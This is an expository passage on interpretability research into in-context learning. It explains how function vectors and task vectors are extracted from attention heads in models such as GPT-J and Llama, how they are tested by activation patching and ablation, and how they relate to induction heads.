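# Function-vector attention heads and what an injected task vector replaces

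## How a model reads examples in a prompt, and what an injected vector might replace

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt and do it on a new input, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, will usually supply the fourth translation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made this ability widely known. In 2023 two research groups found that a single vector accounts for part of it. The vector is read from inside the model while it processes the examples, and it can make the same model do the task on a prompt with no examples. It clearly replaces some of the work of reading examples, but how much is harder to say, because the model does that work in several steps and the vector comes from near the end of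 them.

Research on injected vectors concerns in-context learning in the sense of doing tasks shown by example. The term also has a second meaning, which has caused some confusion. Models predict the later words of a long text better than the early ones, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured in-context learning by the size of that improvement between the 50th and the 500th token. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that this measure and accuracy on tasks shown by example depend on different parts of the model.

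### The parts of a prompt

Take this prompt:

> hot → cold, up → down, big →

The right continuation is "small". If each word, arrow and comma is one token, the unit in which a language model reads text, the prompt has ten positions. The pairs "hot → cold" and "up → down" are the *demonstrations*, and "cold" (position 3) and "down" (position 7) are their *outputs*. "Big", at position 9, is the *query*, the new input that needs an answer. The last arrow, at position 10, is the *final position*. The model predicts each token from the position just before it, so it predicts "small" from the last arrow rather than from "big", and all the information it needs for the answer has to reach that arrow.

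Experimenters vary the separators and often use ten demonstrations instead of two, but the parts stay the same. They also use two altered prompts. A *zero-shot prompt* has only the query, as in "big →". A *shuffled-label prompt* keeps the words and layout but reassigns the outputs at random, as in "hot → down, up → cold, big →", so the demonstrations no longer show the task.

### The residual stream and the attention head

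A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that is used in much of this research, has 28 layers. Each layer contains 16 attention heads, which move information between positions, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately.

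The running vector at a position is the *residual stream*. Writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ for the output of that layer's MLP and $a_{\ell k}$ for the output of its head number $k$, the update is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_k a_{\ell k}$$

Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer writes remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by writing the opposite. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

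The sum also makes injection possible. An experimenter can add another term to it at a chosen layer, and the later layers will process that term as they would a head's output.

Since the MLPs work on one position at a time, only the heads can bring anything about "hot" or "cold" to the last arrow. Leaving aside some scaling and normalization, the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$a(i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\right)$$

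Here $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ as the head receives it, and the attention weight $A_{ij}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from position $i$ to position $j$. The softmax makes these weights positive and ensures they sum to one. Training fixes the two matrices. $W_{QK}$, the *QK circuit*, scores how well one position matches another and so determines where the head attends. $W_{OV}$, the *OV circuit*, determines what the head copies from those positions. To separate the two circuits, Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record all the attention weights, then runs again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In the second run, the head's output is a linear function of the stream at the positions it attends to.

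In the example prompt, a head at the last arrow might put half its attention on "cold" and half on "down". It would then write $\tfrac{1}{2}W_{OV}x_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}W_{OV}x_7$. If its OV circuit preserves the identity of words, the head wrongly pushes the model towards answering "cold" or "down". If the circuit instead discards the identities and keeps what $x_3$ and $x_7$ have in common, for instance that each comes from a word that is the opposite of the one before the arrow, the head moves information about the task to the final position. A plot of attention weights would look the same in both cases. The second case requires $x_3$ to encode more than the word "cold", which is possible by the middle layers because earlier heads may have written information about "hot" there.

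### Induction heads, and what copying cannot do

The best understood mechanism for using context is the *induction head*, which Elhage and colleagues took apart in a model with two layers and no MLPs. On a sequence such as A B … A, it raises the probability of B. Despite the name, the job takes two heads in different layers:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it, and writes down what it finds. The stream at B now contains the information that A came before.
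2. In the second layer, the induction head runs at the second A. Its QK circuit compares the current token with the information about preceding tokens at each earlier position. The match is at B, so the head attends there, and its OV circuit copies B.

Without the previous-token head, a search for the current token would lead back to the first A, and the copying step would yield A again. The head shifts the match forward by one position, so the model instead copies the token that followed the first A as its prediction.

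Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Such a head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, knowledge of which words usually go together does not help. The definition allows for different mechanisms, and in GPT-2 the same group saw signs of a second one that uses stored position information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the induction mechanism grows more complex in larger models, though information about earlier tokens must still travel through the layers before a head can match on it.

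At the last arrow of the example prompt, the current token is "→", which also appears at positions 2 and 6. An induction head there attends to the tokens that followed those earlier arrows, "cold" and "down", and promotes them. A head that matches the last two tokens would need an earlier "big →", which the prompt doesn't contain. If the query were "hot" again, that head would promote "cold", the correct answer. But "small" isn't in the prompt, so a head that only copies tokens can't produce it.

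Olsson and colleagues did argue that some heads do something looser than literal copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that pass the strict test on random tokens and also match by similarity. One of them attends from a word in one language to the matching place in a sentence in another. A head like that might well connect "big" with "hot" because both are adjectives, and attend to "cold", but this wouldn't explain how the model gets from "cold" to "small". They guessed that later layers have to process the translation head's output further, so they in effect concede that attending and copying only partly explain how the model does such tasks.

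### Function vectors and task vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry the task when the answer is not in the prompt. They averaged each head's output over a task's prompts, inserted that average into a prompt with shuffled labels, and looked for heads where this restored the right answer. In GPT-J they kept ten of 448 heads, which they called *function-vector heads*. The sum of the ten average outputs for a task is that task's *function vector*. Adding the antonym vector to the residual stream at the arrow in "big →" often makes the model answer with the opposite. The name comes from programming, where a reference to a function can be used to call it without containing its code. At the final position, these heads attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations, as an induction head would. Three of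 the ten also score highly as induction heads on random tokens, but several do not, so a head's attention pattern on this kind of prompt is not enough to tell which kind of head it is.

A function vector is not just a fixed shift in word meaning, as Todd and colleagues show using antonyms. Suppose that adding some vector $v$ to the embedding of any word gave the embedding of its opposite. Then big + $v$ = small and small + $v$ = big, so $2v = 0$, and the two words would have the same embedding. Requiring only that $v$ move each word nearer to its opposite than to itself does not help, because $v$ would still have to point from "big" towards "small" and from "small" towards "big" at once. Yet one function vector works in both directions. Its effect must therefore depend on the query, so later layers must do part of the computation.

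At about the same time Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a related object by a blunter method. They took the whole hidden state at the final arrow, at one middle layer, and used it to overwrite the state at the same place in a zero-shot prompt. This state is the *task vector*. (The phrase was already in use for a direction in the space of a model's weights, which is a different thing.) To keep the real query out of the vector, they extracted it with a dummy query: for the running example, one might take the state from "hot → cold, up → down, tall →" and put it into "big →". Their picture of the model has two parts,

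$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

where $T$ is the model's answer to demonstrations $S$ and query $x$. A "learning algorithm" $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations into a vector, and a "rule application" $f$ uses the vector on the query without going back to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues say plainly that they do not explain how the model forms the vector or how it uses it.

The two vectors overlap in purpose, but they are not interchangeable in an experiment. A function vector contains only the averaged output of the chosen heads, and adding it preserves whatever the final position has already gathered about "big". A task vector contains everything at the final position of the prompt it came from, including traces of the arrow and the dummy query. Overwriting with it also erases the information about "big" at the arrow's position in the zero-shot prompt, so later layers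 must retrieve the word again from the position of "big" itself, which the injection leaves unchanged. Both procedures are called *injection*, but success with one is only indirect evidence about the other.

### From prompt to answer

Hendel's $\mathcal{A}$ includes several steps. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* by tracing how information moves between positions in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Adding one named stage before the steps they describe and another after gives four stages.

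The model first *encodes* each pair. Heads carry information about "hot" to the position of "cold", so that this position represents the pair and not just the word. In *contextualization*, later demonstrations take in information from earlier ones. This can matter because a single pair may fit several tasks. "Up → down" could be a pair of opposites or one direction followed by another, and "hot → cold" before it favours the first reading. The query, "big", can also pick up information about what sort of inputs came before it. In *aggregation*, the final position gathers information from all the demonstrations, and most of the function-vector heads that Bakalova's group identified act at this step. In *execution*, the later layers apply "give the opposite" to "big" and produce "small".

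In Gemma-2 2B, contextualization tends to happen in the lower half of the network and aggregation in the middle and upper layers, though the two stages overlap somewhat.

| Stage | In "hot → cold, up → down, big →" | In "big →" with an injected vector |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | "Cold" takes in "hot"; "down" takes in "up" | There are no pairs to encode |
| Contextualization | "Down" takes in information from "cold"; "up" and "big" take in information from earlier inputs | "Big" has no earlier inputs to draw on |
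| Aggregation | Heads at the last arrow gather from "cold" and "down" | The heads still run but find no demonstrations; the vector supplies a substitute for their output |
| Execution | Later layers combine the task with "big" | The same layers run, with the injected vector in the stream |

### What the vector might replace

It is unclear whether a vector added at a middle layer replaces all the stages before execution or only the last of them, aggregation. The right-hand column of the table seems to favour the first possibility. The prompt "big →" has no examples to encode or contextualize, so if the model still answers "small", it has evidently managed without those stages. But the vector comes from prompts in which those stages did run, and it may summarize their results. In that case, the experimenter has moved their work to another prompt without showing that it is unnecessary.

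A single injected vector can replace the demonstrations if all of their influence on the answer passes through the function-vector heads at the final position. But they may also influence the answer by other routes. In a full prompt, the demonstrations change the residual stream at "big" itself, and a vector added at the arrow doesn't reproduce that change. Heads in later layers could also read "cold" and "down" directly in a full prompt, but those words are absent from a zero-shot prompt. Heads outside the chosen set may contribute too. The vector will have less effect than the demonstrations to the extent that a task uses these other routes.

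The usual function vector is a mean over many prompts, so it cannot reflect how the model weighs the demonstrations in a given prompt, for instance by relying more on a clear pair than on an ambiguous one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, therefore compute a separate vector for each prompt. They describe how individual examples make up the vector as still unknown when they began their work, three years after the vector's discovery.

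What an injected vector replaces may also depend on the prompt. In a shuffled-label prompt, the early stages still process demonstrations, which show no consistent task but do show the layout and the kind of word the answer should be. The vector has less to supply there than in the bare prompt "big →", and Todd and colleagues got higher accuracy with shuffled labels. High accuracy in that setting is therefore weaker evidence that the vector replaces everything before execution.

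Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each has limits. Swapping activations between prompts identifies heads that can carry a task, and removing those heads tests whether the model depends on them in normal use. Checkpoints saved during training show whether function-vector heads develop from induction heads. Analyzing the QK and OV circuits separately shows what information reaches the heads and from where. Injecting the vector shows what it is sufficient for, and tracing its downstream effects shows what later layers must still do. Theory identifies tasks that no single vector should be able to convey, which experimenters can then test.

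Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, injected function vectors into Gemma 2 2B on a pattern-completion task and then switched off one group of heads at a time at the final position. The model kept most of the recovered accuracy without the heads that infer the pattern, but lost most of it without the later heads that retrieve the answer.

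## Finding the heads by swapping activations between prompts

Todd and colleagues found the function-vector heads by copying activations from normal prompts into shuffled-label prompts, which differ only in the pairing of inputs with outputs. If copying one attention head's output into a shuffled prompt makes the right answer more likely, that output must contain some of the information the shuffling destroyed. Interpretability researchers usually call this swap *activation patching*. The method is a form of *causal mediation analysis*, which looks for the intermediate parts of a system through which a cause (here, the demonstrations) produces an effect (the answer).

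Swapping a head's output between prompts directly tests whether the head influences the answer. Reading the task off that output would not show this, because a classifier could probably tell antonym prompts from translation prompts using activations from many parts of the network, including parts with no influence on the answer.

Todd and colleagues had started with a cruder experiment. In GPT-J, they averaged the whole final-position state at layer 12 over antonym prompts and added the average to zero-shot prompts. The model then produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. They wanted to know which heads were responsible, but the whole state combines the outputs of every head and MLP up to that layer.

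### The procedure

For each task $t$, they took a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten correct demonstrations each, keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly. They recorded the output of every head at the final position and averaged it:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell k} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell k}(p)$$

Here $a_{\ell k}(p)$ is the output of head $k$ in layer $\ell$ at the final position of prompt $p$. The queries and demonstrations differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging should mostly remove what is specific to any one of them and leave what the prompts have in common.

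They then ran the model on a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$ and noted $f(\tilde p)[y]$, the probability it gives to the right answer $y$. A second run on the same prompt replaces the output of a single head with its average from the normal prompts. Everything else runs as usual, so later layers respond to the replacement. The gain in probability is the head's *causal indirect effect* (CIE) on that prompt:

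$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell k} \mid \tilde p) = f\!\left(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell k} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell k}\right)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Averaging the CIE over the set $\tilde P_t$ of shuffled prompts for each task, and then over the set $\mathcal T$ of tasks, gives the *average indirect effect* (AIE):

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell k}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal T}\;\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\;\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell k} \mid \tilde p)\Big)$$

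For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. In all 18, the answer does not appear in the prompt, and the model does better with ten demonstrations than it would by always giving the most common answer. Testing each of the 448 heads on every prompt takes 201,600 swaps.

The heads with the highest AIE form the set $\mathcal A$, and the function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

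$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,k) \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell k}$$

The set $\mathcal A$ is the same for every task, so the antonym vector and the country-capital vector come from the same heads. They differ only because those heads produce different outputs on antonym prompts and capital prompts.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the scores work. It lists the probability of the right answer on three shuffled antonym prompts, without a swap and with the average output of head A or head B swapped in.

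| Invented example | No swap | Head A swapped | Head B swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Head A has CIEs of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Head B has CIEs of 0.01, 0.01 and −0.02, which average zero. If the averages on a second task are 0.04 for A and 0.02 for B, their AIEs over the two tasks are 0.06 and 0.01. Suppose the experimenter keeps A and a third head, C, and drops B. In a residual stream with only two dimensions (GPT-J's has 4,096), A's average antonym output might be (0.5, −1.0) and C's (0.2, 0.4). The antonym function vector would be their sum, (0.7, −0.6).

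The chosen heads are in different layers, but the formula adds their outputs into one vector for use at one layer. This is reasonable because all heads write to the same residual stream, and nearby layers read it in similar ways. Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's average output at its original layer. In zero-shot prompts, this worked about as well as the single vector on most of six tasks, though it did worse on English-French translation and better on converting verbs to the past tense.

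### Which heads scored highest

Todd and colleagues assembled over 40 tasks. Most have one-word answers, such as opposites, plurals, translations, capitals and currencies, and some ask the model to pick an item from a list. In GPT-J, adding more than about ten heads to the vector brought little further benefit for most tasks, so they used ten. For larger models they increased the number roughly in proportion to the model's total number of heads: 20 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 50 in the 13-billion version and in GPT-NeoX, and 100 in the 70-billion version. All these counts are two or three percent of a model's heads. Because they follow a rule of thumb, the 100 does not measure how many heads carry a task in a large model.

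The best single head in GPT-J has an AIE of about 0.053, meaning that swapping its activation raises the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points on average. In Llama 2, the highest AIE is about 0.047 in the 7-billion version and 0.037 in the 70-billion version. No head restores a task alone, but the high-scoring heads in GPT-J are fairly consistent across tasks. This is the main reason to treat them as general carriers of task information rather than as ten task-specific heads.

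The heads cluster in the early-middle layers of GPT-J and in the middle layers of Llama 2. In GPT-NeoX, which has 44 layers, most are between layers 10 and 20. There are exceptions, such as one of GPT-J's top ten heads, which is in layer 24 of 28.

The ten heads attend mostly to the demonstrations' outputs, as induction heads would, so Todd and colleagues ran the prefix-matching test on every head in GPT-J, using repeated random tokens. The score is the average share of attention that a head at the second A in a sequence A B … A puts on B. Three of the ten score well: head 1 in layer 8 (0.49), head 10 in layer 12 (0.56) and head 6 in layer 24 (0.31). Some heads outside the ten also match prefixes strongly but have little effect on the answer in the swap test.

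Todd and colleagues concluded that induction heads help form function vectors, along with heads of some other kind. However, the test for induction heads uses random sequences, where a head that finds earlier words by their meaning or their role in the prompt would have nothing to match. A low score therefore rules out only literal matching.

### What the swaps can miss

The method swaps activations only at the final position. A head that carries information from "hot" to "cold", or from one demonstration to the next, does so earlier in the prompt, so this role cannot give it a high AIE, however much the model depends on it. The method finds heads in the aggregation stage because it tests only that stage. Its results provide very little evidence about how much of the task the model has worked out before aggregation begins.

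Testing heads one at a time is also risky, because a head's effect can depend on what the other heads are doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines this in GPT-2 small on a different task, completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Some of the model's 144 heads are backups for the heads that normally supply the name, and four of these behave much like the heads they back up. These four rank between 4th and 12th when the rest of the network processes a corrupted prompt, as in Todd and colleagues' procedure, but between 15th and 128th when it processes a clean one. Some other heads have almost no effect in a corrupted prompt and contribute only when particular later heads are active, so swapping one head at a time would miss them. GPT-2 small is much smaller than GPT-J and the task doesn't involve learning from examples, so these results are a reason for caution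 about the AIE ranking in GPT-J but don't prove it wrong.

The mean over 100 prompts also loses any useful variation with the query, and the average over tasks favours heads that contribute to many tasks. A head that adds 0.30 to the probability of the right answer on one of 18 tasks and nothing on the others has an AIE of 0.017, so it ranks below a head that adds 0.02 on every task.

A head scores only if swapping in its activation makes the right answer more likely, so heads that suppress that answer never enter the set. A head also gains little by supplying what the shuffled prompt already shows, so one that carries only the layout or the kind of word to produce will look unimportant. Even with shuffled labels and no swap, GPT-J gets 39% of answers right on six representative tasks, compared with 5.5% with no demonstrations. Both figures cover only queries that GPT-J answers correctly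 after ten proper demonstrations.

A high-scoring head may also carry information that the shuffled prompt already contained, because the swap inserts the head's entire output and the AIE doesn't penalize such information. The function vector then sums these entire outputs.

### Choosing heads by how unusual their outputs are

Running a separate swap for every head takes a lot of compute in large models, so a common shortcut, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the heads at once. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares the shortcut with full swaps in Llama 3.1 70B, using the same prompts. The two methods share 95% of their top 20 heads and 91% of their top 150. Their rank correlation over all heads is only 0.60, so the shortcut finds the strongest heads well but is poor at ordering the rest.

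Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, choose heads without any swaps. A "mean field", a term from physics, replaces many particular interactions with their average. Adler and colleagues run a model over ordinary web text and record how much attention each head pays, on average, from one kind of token to another. From this they predict what the head would write at a token of type $s$ if it attended purely by habit:

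$$\hat a^{\,\ell k}_{s} = \sum_{u} P^{\ell k}_{su}\, v^{\ell k}(c_u)$$

$P^{\ell k}_{su}$ is the head's average attention from tokens of type $s$ to tokens of type $u$. The vector $c_u$ is the average state of type-$u$ tokens when they reach the head's layer, and $v^{\ell k}(c_u)$ is what the head's OV circuit would copy from it. Their prompts end in a colon, so they compare each head's average output on a task's prompts with the prediction for a colon:

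$$r^{\ell k} = \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell k} - \hat a^{\,\ell k}_{:}$$

The first term is the same average that Todd and colleagues use. Adler and colleagues rank heads by the length of $r^{\ell k}$ and keep the top ten. After the pass over web text, their method takes one ordinary run per prompt and needs no shuffled prompts.

The two rankings measure different things. A high AIE means a head's output helps the model reach the right answer, whereas a long deviation means only that the output is far from the head's output at a typical colon. Many things could cause such a deviation, including the repetitive layout of a list of examples.

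Adler and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in Gemma-2 2B, choosing ten heads with each. They built vectors from each set of heads in two ways, by summing the average outputs, as Todd and colleagues do, and by summing the deviations $r^{\ell k}$. The table shows how often the model answered correctly on 120 test queries per task when they added each vector to a zero-shot prompt.

| Task | Heads in common | AIE heads, average outputs | AIE heads, deviations | Mean-field heads, average outputs | Mean-field heads, deviations |
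|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2 of 10 | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 2–3 of 10 | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 3 of 10 | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 2 of 10 | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 2–3 of 10 | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 2 of 10 | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

The mean-field heads do better on four of the six tasks with average outputs, while the AIE heads do better on four with deviations. Neither method is reliable on every task. The mean-field heads are nearly useless for capitals and currencies, where their outputs are unusual but unhelpful, and the AIE heads barely work for translation.

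Subtracting the habitual output improves the AIE heads' vector on five tasks and leaves capitals unchanged. It doesn't help the mean-field heads' vector, and makes it slightly worse on four tasks. Presumably the AIE heads write a good deal at any colon, in any text, and this extra output interferes in a zero-shot prompt. If so, a sizeable part of the standard function vector is unrelated to the task.

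The two sets of heads also come from different depths. The AIE heads are mostly in layers 12 to 15 of Gemma's 26, and the same head ranks first on all six tasks. The mean-field heads are mostly in layers 6 to 9 and vary more from task to task. For antonyms and the past tense, either set alone is enough to get most answers right, so more than one set of heads can convey a task in this model. In GPT-J, by contrast, the mean-field method picks four to seven of Todd and colleagues' ten heads, and the two methods tie on every task.

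In GPT-2 small, the deviation vector for capitals made the model name a capital city for all 120 test queries, but the city was almost never the right one. At least in a model this small, a vector can evidently specify the kind of answer without specifying how to get from the query to the answer.

### Instructions in place of demonstrations

A user can set a task with demonstrations or with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", followed by the query. If the function-vector heads carry the task itself, swapping activations should identify the same heads for both kinds of prompt.

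Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the swap procedure to test this. They had a large model write many candidate instructions for each of 50 tasks, nearly all from Todd and colleagues' collection, and kept the five per task that worked best with the model under study. Instructions have no labels to shuffle, so they made uninformative prompts by replacing the instruction with nonsense tokens about as probable under the model as the original, a snippet of Wikipedia text, or an instruction for a different task. They averaged each head's effect over all three kinds of prompt and kept the top 20 heads.

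These instruction-based heads produce working function vectors, which raised zero-shot accuracy from under 20% to over 50% in the best models. But most of them differ from the heads found with demonstrations. The top 20 heads for demonstrations and the top 20 for instructions have seven in common in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and four in common in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. This is more than chance would predict, since two random selections of 20 would share less than one head on average.

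The effects are also spread across more heads with instructions. In the twelve models that Davidson and colleagues examined, the average effect of the ten strongest heads for demonstrations is 2.7 to 6.5 times that of the ten strongest for instructions. For the top 100 heads, the ratio falls to between 1.2 and 3.4. A small set of heads is therefore a better summary of how models learn a task from examples than of how they follow an instruction.

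Davidson and colleagues also report that heads chosen with instructions have a larger effect on demonstration prompts than heads chosen with demonstrations have on instruction prompts. They infer that following instructions draws on heads with a minor role in learning from demonstrations, and that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability. Their results allow another reading, because the asymmetry reverses when each effect is measured as a share of the best heads' effect on the same prompts. This holds in all four models for which they give these figures. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the instruction heads have an average effect of 0.0041 on demonstration prompts, which is 16% of the best heads' 0.0256. The demonstration heads have an effect of 0.0027 on instruction prompts, which is 37% of the best heads' 0.0072.

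They consider whether effects are simply larger for demonstrations, but reject this explanation because the median effect over all heads is higher for instructions. But the median head has almost no effect in either case, so the median is a poor guide to the effects of the strongest heads. In a further experiment, vectors that combined instruction heads with outputs recorded on demonstration prompts usually worked better than the reverse combination, but this could also just mean that demonstrations produce stronger outputs.

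Part of the difference between the two sets of heads may come from the uninformative prompts. Shuffled demonstrations clearly show that there is a task, with inputs, outputs and a fixed layout. Because nonsense tokens and Wikipedia snippets don't show this, swapping activations into those prompts can favour heads that signal that there is a task as well as heads that specify which task it is. Davidson and colleagues found that one of their three baselines, an instruction for another task, selects somewhat different heads from the other two. They suggest that this is because such an instruction still shows that there is a task.

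Training after the initial language modelling matters more for instructions than for demonstrations, and instruction vectors work much better in models that have had it. In OLMo 2, which has published checkpoints, they improved after training on example responses and again after training on preferences. In the main models, the number of heads that instructions and demonstrations share is the same before and after this later training, which suggests that the training builds up a separate route for instructions and leaves the demonstration heads largely unchanged.

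### The same task in another format

Todd and colleagues tested their vectors with 20 other prompt templates and found that much of the effect survived. Those templates vary the labels and punctuation around each pair but keep the question open-ended. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied the prompts more. They wrote prompts for seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and cause and effect, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English, where each demonstration lists four options and gives the letter of the right one. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

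The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, whatever the relation. Function vectors for the same relation are almost at right angles when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. The multiple-choice antonym vector is thus more similar to the multiple-choice plural vector than to the open-ended antonym vector. This was still true when the model answered with a word instead of a letter.

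Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs do follow the relation. They compared each head's outputs on every pair among 1,050 prompts and scored the head by how well the similarities matched a simple pattern, high when two prompts share a relation and low otherwise, regardless of format. The summed outputs of the highest-scoring heads are called *concept vectors*. These heads lie at similar depths to the function-vector heads but are almost entirely different. In the four models, the top 20 heads of each kind have one, zero, four and one in common.

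Function vectors and concept vectors behave differently on mixed prompts. Opiełka and colleagues gave the model three antonym pairs, two English-French translations and then a query. When the query is "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favours the French translation. Adding the antonym function vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in those prompts start with one. Concept vectors from the same three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points. The researchers multiplied all these vectors by ten, which may exaggerate any information about format they contain.

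Concept vectors can't replace function vectors, though, because they have almost no effect in zero-shot prompts. The concept-vector heads also don't stand out in the swap test. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may recognize the relation while the function-vector heads apply it, or that they form a backup route. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

### Task and format in the same output

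The near-right angles make it tempting to conclude that function vectors from different formats have nothing in common. That doesn't follow. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part $F$ and a task part $C$, at right angles to each other and with the same lengths throughout. Two tasks in the same format share $F$ only, and their similarity is

$$\frac{|F|^2}{|F|^2+|C|^2}$$

If this equals 0.90, the task part makes up a tenth of the squared length. For one task in two formats whose format parts are unrelated, the similarity is $|C|^2/(|F|^2+|C|^2)$, or 0.10, even though the task part is identical. This kind of comparison can therefore fail to reveal a shared task part when the format part is large.

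Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared representation of the task should show up in the cosine similarity. They checked three heads that are important in all three formats and found that these heads' outputs, too, are nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. But the same arithmetic applies to individual heads. A better test would first subtract each format's average vector and then compare what is left.

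Their swaps between formats are more informative. They took average head outputs from one format and inserted them into corrupted prompts of another. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the right answer in English open-ended prompts by up to 0.23 for a single head, so something in those outputs must be usable in both formats. Three of the five strongest heads were among the usual top five function-vector heads. The largest gain in the opposite direction was only 0.02, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer also requires the model to find the right option and give its letter, and an open-ended prompt provides no information about either.

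The function-vector heads therefore seem to carry both the task and the form its answer should take. The swap test selects heads that carry the task, but it doesn't remove the answer's form from their outputs. A function vector from open-ended English prompts thus conveys something closer to "give the opposite, as an English word" than to the idea of opposites alone. This affects what injection can show, because a zero-shot prompt such as "big →" lacks both the task and the format of the demonstrations, and the vector may succeed there partly by supplying both.

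## Removing function-vector heads and induction heads

Swapping activations shows that a head's output can restore the right answer in a damaged prompt, but the model may not rely on that head when the demonstrations are intact, because other heads might supply the same information. To test reliance, researchers remove heads while running the model on an intact prompt and measure how much worse it performs, a method called *ablation*. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over some collection of text, which disturbs later layers less because the average is more like their usual input.

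### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Their measure uses the loss at a token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Writing $L_k(n)$ for the loss at the $k$-th token of text $n$, the *token-loss difference* over $N$ texts is

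$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(L_{50}(n) - L_{500}(n)\big)$$

Olsson and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order and called the result an in-context learning score. Yin and Steinhardt later gave it its present name and reversed the sign, so a higher value means the model gains more from context. The value settles at about 0.4 nats (natural-log units) early in training. At that level, a model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average.

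In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all of this gain. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models, where the evidence was mainly that induction heads form at the same time as the gain appears, and they rated that evidence as correlational. They knew that other researchers measured in-context learning by accuracy on tasks shown by example, but they preferred the loss because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and they expected the two measures to correlate on average.

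One of their examples of looser matching used lines such as "July bird: 0" and "June grape: 1", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From each colon, one induction head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. They examined where the head attended but didn't remove it.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the missing test on tasks of this kind. They used Llama 3 8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2 20B (2,304 heads). They ranked the heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens and removed the top 1% or 3%, replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

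In the letter tasks, the model must label a sequence "Foo" if it follows a pattern and "Bar" if it is random. The patterns are repetition (X H X H), recursion (V D D D) and centre-embedding (X B V B X). In the word tasks, the label depends on the categories of two words. For example, "grape shark" (fruit, animal) is "Foo" and "couch soldier" (furniture, profession) is "Bar". The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy with ten demonstrations, or twenty for the task with four labels.

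| Task | No removal | Top 1% induction | Random 1% | Top 3% induction | Random 3% |
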